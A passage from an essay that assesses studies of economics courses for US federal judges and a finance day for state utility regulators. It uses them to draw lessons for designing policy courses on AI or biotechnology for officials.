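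The prison result holds up best. It stays positive in all 24 versions that Ash and colleagues report, including those that count every sentence equally. However, a stricter statistical check could not rule out that these judges' sentencing was already changing in a way that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

Ash and colleagues also used a hand-coded sample of about 5% of appeals to estimate how much more conservative the course made judges in labour and regulation cases. The estimate is 30 points in the short run but five over all years. From the lower figure, they calculate that the course could explain a tenth of the rise in conservative judging from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. That calculation is little more than a guess, because the margin of error on the five points runs from a fall of about nine to a rise of about 19.

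### A discipline or an outlook

Corporations and conservative foundations paid for much of the judges' course. Manne once wrote to eleven large companies asking for $10,000 each and stressing the course's relevance to antitrust law, which limits monopolies. All eleven paid within weeks. Many donors had cases before the federal courts, and a *Washington Post* reporter pointed out in 1980 that a judge who attended might later hear a case involving one of them.

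The course's teachers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and Paul Samuelson, who was more liberal. But George Priest, a regular teacher on the course, said that the liberal economists were confined to topics they did not know well. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous," he wrote. A former director recalled that Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, and that Orley Ashenfelter, another well-known economist, used the weather to predict the price of wine. An organiser could therefore invite speakers from both sides and still have only one side teach the sessions on regulation.

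One reading of the study is that judges learned to weigh the costs of a regulation as well as its benefits. A judge who had never thought about those costs might reasonably reject more regulations afterwards. Robert Carter, a judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy" but said the course had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain. An earlier study by Baye and Wright found that losing parties appealed less often against the antitrust decisions of judges with such training, which suggests that those decisions were sounder or at least easier to accept. Appeal judges' votes also showed no clear shift in cases unrelated to economics, although we would expect one if the course had simply made them more conservative.

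The other reading, that judges absorbed their teachers' outlook, fits the prison result better. Economics does not clearly favour harsher sentences, since prison may deter crime but also costs taxpayers money and takes people out of work. Criminal law was not a major part of the syllabus either. Judges seem to have carried a general attitude into a subject that the course hardly taught, without reasoning more statistically. If their reasoning had improved, we might also expect other courts to cite their opinions more often, but they did not.

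Ash and colleagues see a sign of the teachers' influence in drug cases. Friedman usually began by arguing for legalising recreational drugs, and the course raised the use of prison by only about five points for drug crimes, compared with eight for other crimes. The gap between these estimates could be due to chance, so it adds little to either reading. The results on antitrust, the donors' main interest, do not settle the matter either. The researchers had only 313 votes for their short-run analysis and found no clear change in how judges treated monopolies.

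A better test would sort the agency cases by the merits of the regulation. Judges who had learned to compare costs with benefits should have rejected more of the wasteful regulations and upheld the worthwhile ones at least as often as before, while judges who had absorbed a dislike of regulation would have rejected more of both. The study counts votes against agencies without assessing whether each agency was right, so its results cannot distinguish between these changes.

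### What utility regulators decide

Most American households cannot choose who owns the wires or gas pipes that serve them, so state commissions limit what the owner can charge. To do this, a commission sets a return on equity, the rate of profit the company may earn on its shareholders' investment. The company is not guaranteed to earn this return. RMI, an energy research organisation, distinguishes the return on equity from the cost of equity, which is the return investors require before they will invest.

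In 1923 the Supreme Court held that a utility deserves a return similar to that of other businesses with similar risks. Financial economists often use the capital asset pricing model to estimate that return. The model starts with the return on a safe investment and adds a premium for risk. The premium depends on the company's "beta", which measures how strongly its shares move with the stock market. A beta of 1 means they typically move in step with the market, and most utilities have a beta below 1.

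Suppose a safe investment pays 5%, the whole stock market is likely to return 12%, and a utility has a beta of 0.7. The market's premium is 7 points, so the utility's is 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 points, and its shareholders should expect 9.9%. If they have invested $1 billion, that is $99 million a year. Now suppose the safe rate falls to 2% and the market's premium stays the same. The return under the model is then 6.9%, or $69 million. If a commission keeps the return at the usual 10%, customers will pay $31 million a year more than that.

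Commissions more often use another method, which adds a share's dividend yield to the dividend's expected growth rate. If a $30 share will pay $2 next year and the dividend will then grow by 3% a year, the return is 6.7% + 3% = 9.7%, close to the first answer. But if the utility's expert forecasts 5% growth, the answer rises to 11.7%. A commissioner who cannot challenge that forecast can do little but accept it or pick a number on other grounds.

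In a preliminary draft, *The Utility of Finance*, Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017) examined nearly a thousand decisions by American and Canadian commissions between 2005 and 2016. The most common award was exactly 10%. Awards fell from nearly 11% to about 9.5% over the period, but interest rates fell faster, so the gap between the average award and the return on long-term US government bonds widened from about 5.5 percentage points to 7.5. It widened even though utilities' shares had become less sensitive to the market since 2008.

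If commissions followed the model, each extra point in its predicted risk premium would widen the gap between the award and the bond rate by one point. In the simplest comparisons, the gap narrowed slightly. After the researchers adjusted for differences between years, it hardly changed. Carnegie Mellon University describes a similar finding by its researchers Fischbeck and Rode, who concluded that regulators often claim to rely on the model but must be doing something else.

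### One day of finance for regulators

Starting in 2004, the University of Colorado's Silicon Flatirons Center held a one-week workshop nearly every year on economics and regulation for state commissioners and their staff. In 2008 it added six hours of finance. By 2016, 29 commissions had sent someone to a workshop that included finance, and six others had sent people only to the earlier workshops.

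This change in the programme let Azgad-Tromer and Talley compare commissions that had received the finance day with others that had attended the workshop but had not yet had that day, or never had it. A commission that sends people to a workshop may be more serious about economics than one that doesn't, and comparing only commissions that attended removes some of this difference. But a commission that came after 2008 may have come because it wanted the finance training.

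The half-point fall that they report after training sounds substantial, but it comes from only part of their calculation. They estimated two effects:

- A change in the general level of awards. Trained commissions' awards fell by between 0.25 and 0.55 points, depending on the version. The result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two versions out of eight.
- A change in how closely awards followed risk. For each extra point of predicted premium, trained commissions raised their awards by at most 0.08 points more than untrained ones did. The model calls for a full point, and none of these estimates was statistically significant.

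The first figure on its own applies to a company with a predicted premium of zero. For a utility with a premium of four points, the two effects together imply that training lowered the award by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points. The draft does not test whether that total differs reliably from zero. A reduction of that size would save customers $2 million to $3 million a year on $1 billion of equity, which is still a large return on one day of teaching.

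Commissioners seem to have given a little less to most utilities, which they could have done after learning only that awards are usually too high. If they had learned to use the model, they should have given less to safe utilities and more to risky ones, so that awards followed risk more closely.

The course may well have taught that too. In slides for one year's finance day, *Introduction to Corporate Finance, and Applications to Regulated Industries*, Talley (2014) explained the model with the same 5%, 12% and 0.7 as the example above. But Talley also mocked the argument that a return set slightly too low leads to ruin, with a diagram that ended in the collapse of civilisation. Talley called the argument plausible, then gave several reasons to doubt it, including that customers, who pay when the return is too high, are poorly organised. These reasons may be good, but they also encourage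 commissioners to make lower awards, whether or not they can calculate a beta.

Talley taught the finance day every year and then helped evaluate it. The draft discloses this, but an outside evaluator would have had less reason to hope for a good result. The study also counts a commission as trained from the first year any commissioner or staff member attended. That person might have worked on other cases or left the next year, so the effect on someone who attended and then decided a case could be larger than the estimates suggest.

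### Whether the finance benchmark is the right test

The law requires a return that matches the risk, so it is reasonable to check commissions' awards against a model that prices risk. The American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, wants legislators to require that the return equal the market cost of capital. But nobody can observe that cost directly. Experts disagree about which interest rate counts as safe and how much the stock market is likely to earn. Many utilities belong to larger companies and have no share price of their own, so an expert has to use a beta from another source. Talley acknowledged in the slides that the model predicts imperfectly and encouraged regulators to ask experts for a range instead of a single number.

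A commission may also have good reasons to depart from the model. Electricity companies need spare capacity for storms and sudden demand, and the public could have to pay to rescue a bankrupt utility. A higher return might help prevent shortages and bankruptcy, though it might also reward a company for building more than its customers need. Commissions may instead be giving in to the industry, as capture theory predicts. In the versions of the analysis that allow for lasting differences between states, fully elected commissions awarded around one point less than fully appointed ones, a larger gap than the one associated with training. Azgad-Tromer and Talley accept that closer agreement with the model would not necessarily make the public better off.

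The benchmark is therefore a fair test of whether regulators used what they had learned, but only a partial test of whether they decided well. A fuller test would follow the utilities after the decision. If companies awarded lower returns could still raise money, maintain their networks and avoid blackouts, the lower returns were probably an improvement. If they cut maintenance or their credit ratings fell, customers might have saved money at first but been worse off later.

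### Designing a course on AI or biotechnology

These studies do not show how long a course should be. The judges had at least two weeks and the regulators had six hours, but they also differed in their jobs, their subject and their freedom to change their decisions. The finance day had one clear advantage over a general boot camp because it covered a number that every commission must set repeatedly, so participants could use the lesson at their next hearing. A day on reading developers' safety reports would similarly suit the EU's AI Office, whose staff must judge them regularly. A congressional aide may never see such a report, and would probably gain more from learning what questions a law should require a regulator to ask.

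A course can influence decisions on subjects it barely covers. The judges' sentencing changed although little of their course was about sentencing. A biotechnology course taught mainly through stories of delayed approvals could make officials impatient with every review, including necessary ones, while stories of escaped organisms might make them suspicious of harmless products. Organisers could reduce this risk by pairing examples that teach opposite lessons, such as a delay that led to deaths and a delay that revealed a serious hazard.

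A sponsor can influence a course without dictating its content. Manne's donors paid for a respectable academic subject, and the teachers who presented its most political parts mostly agreed with one another. Organisers who publish a list of donors and speakers, as some of today's boot camps do, should also state who teaches which subject, because a critic of industry who speaks on the history of computing does not balance an executive who speaks on regulation.

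Organisers also need to choose an outcome that separates skill from attitude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials read equal numbers of sound and faulty safety reports and accept 70% of each before training. After one course, they accept 50% of each, while after another they accept 70% of the sound reports and 30% of the faulty ones. Both courses cut overall acceptance from 70% to 50%, but only the second taught officials to find the faults. An evaluator who recorded only the overall figure, as the study of judges did with votes against agencies, would miss this difference.
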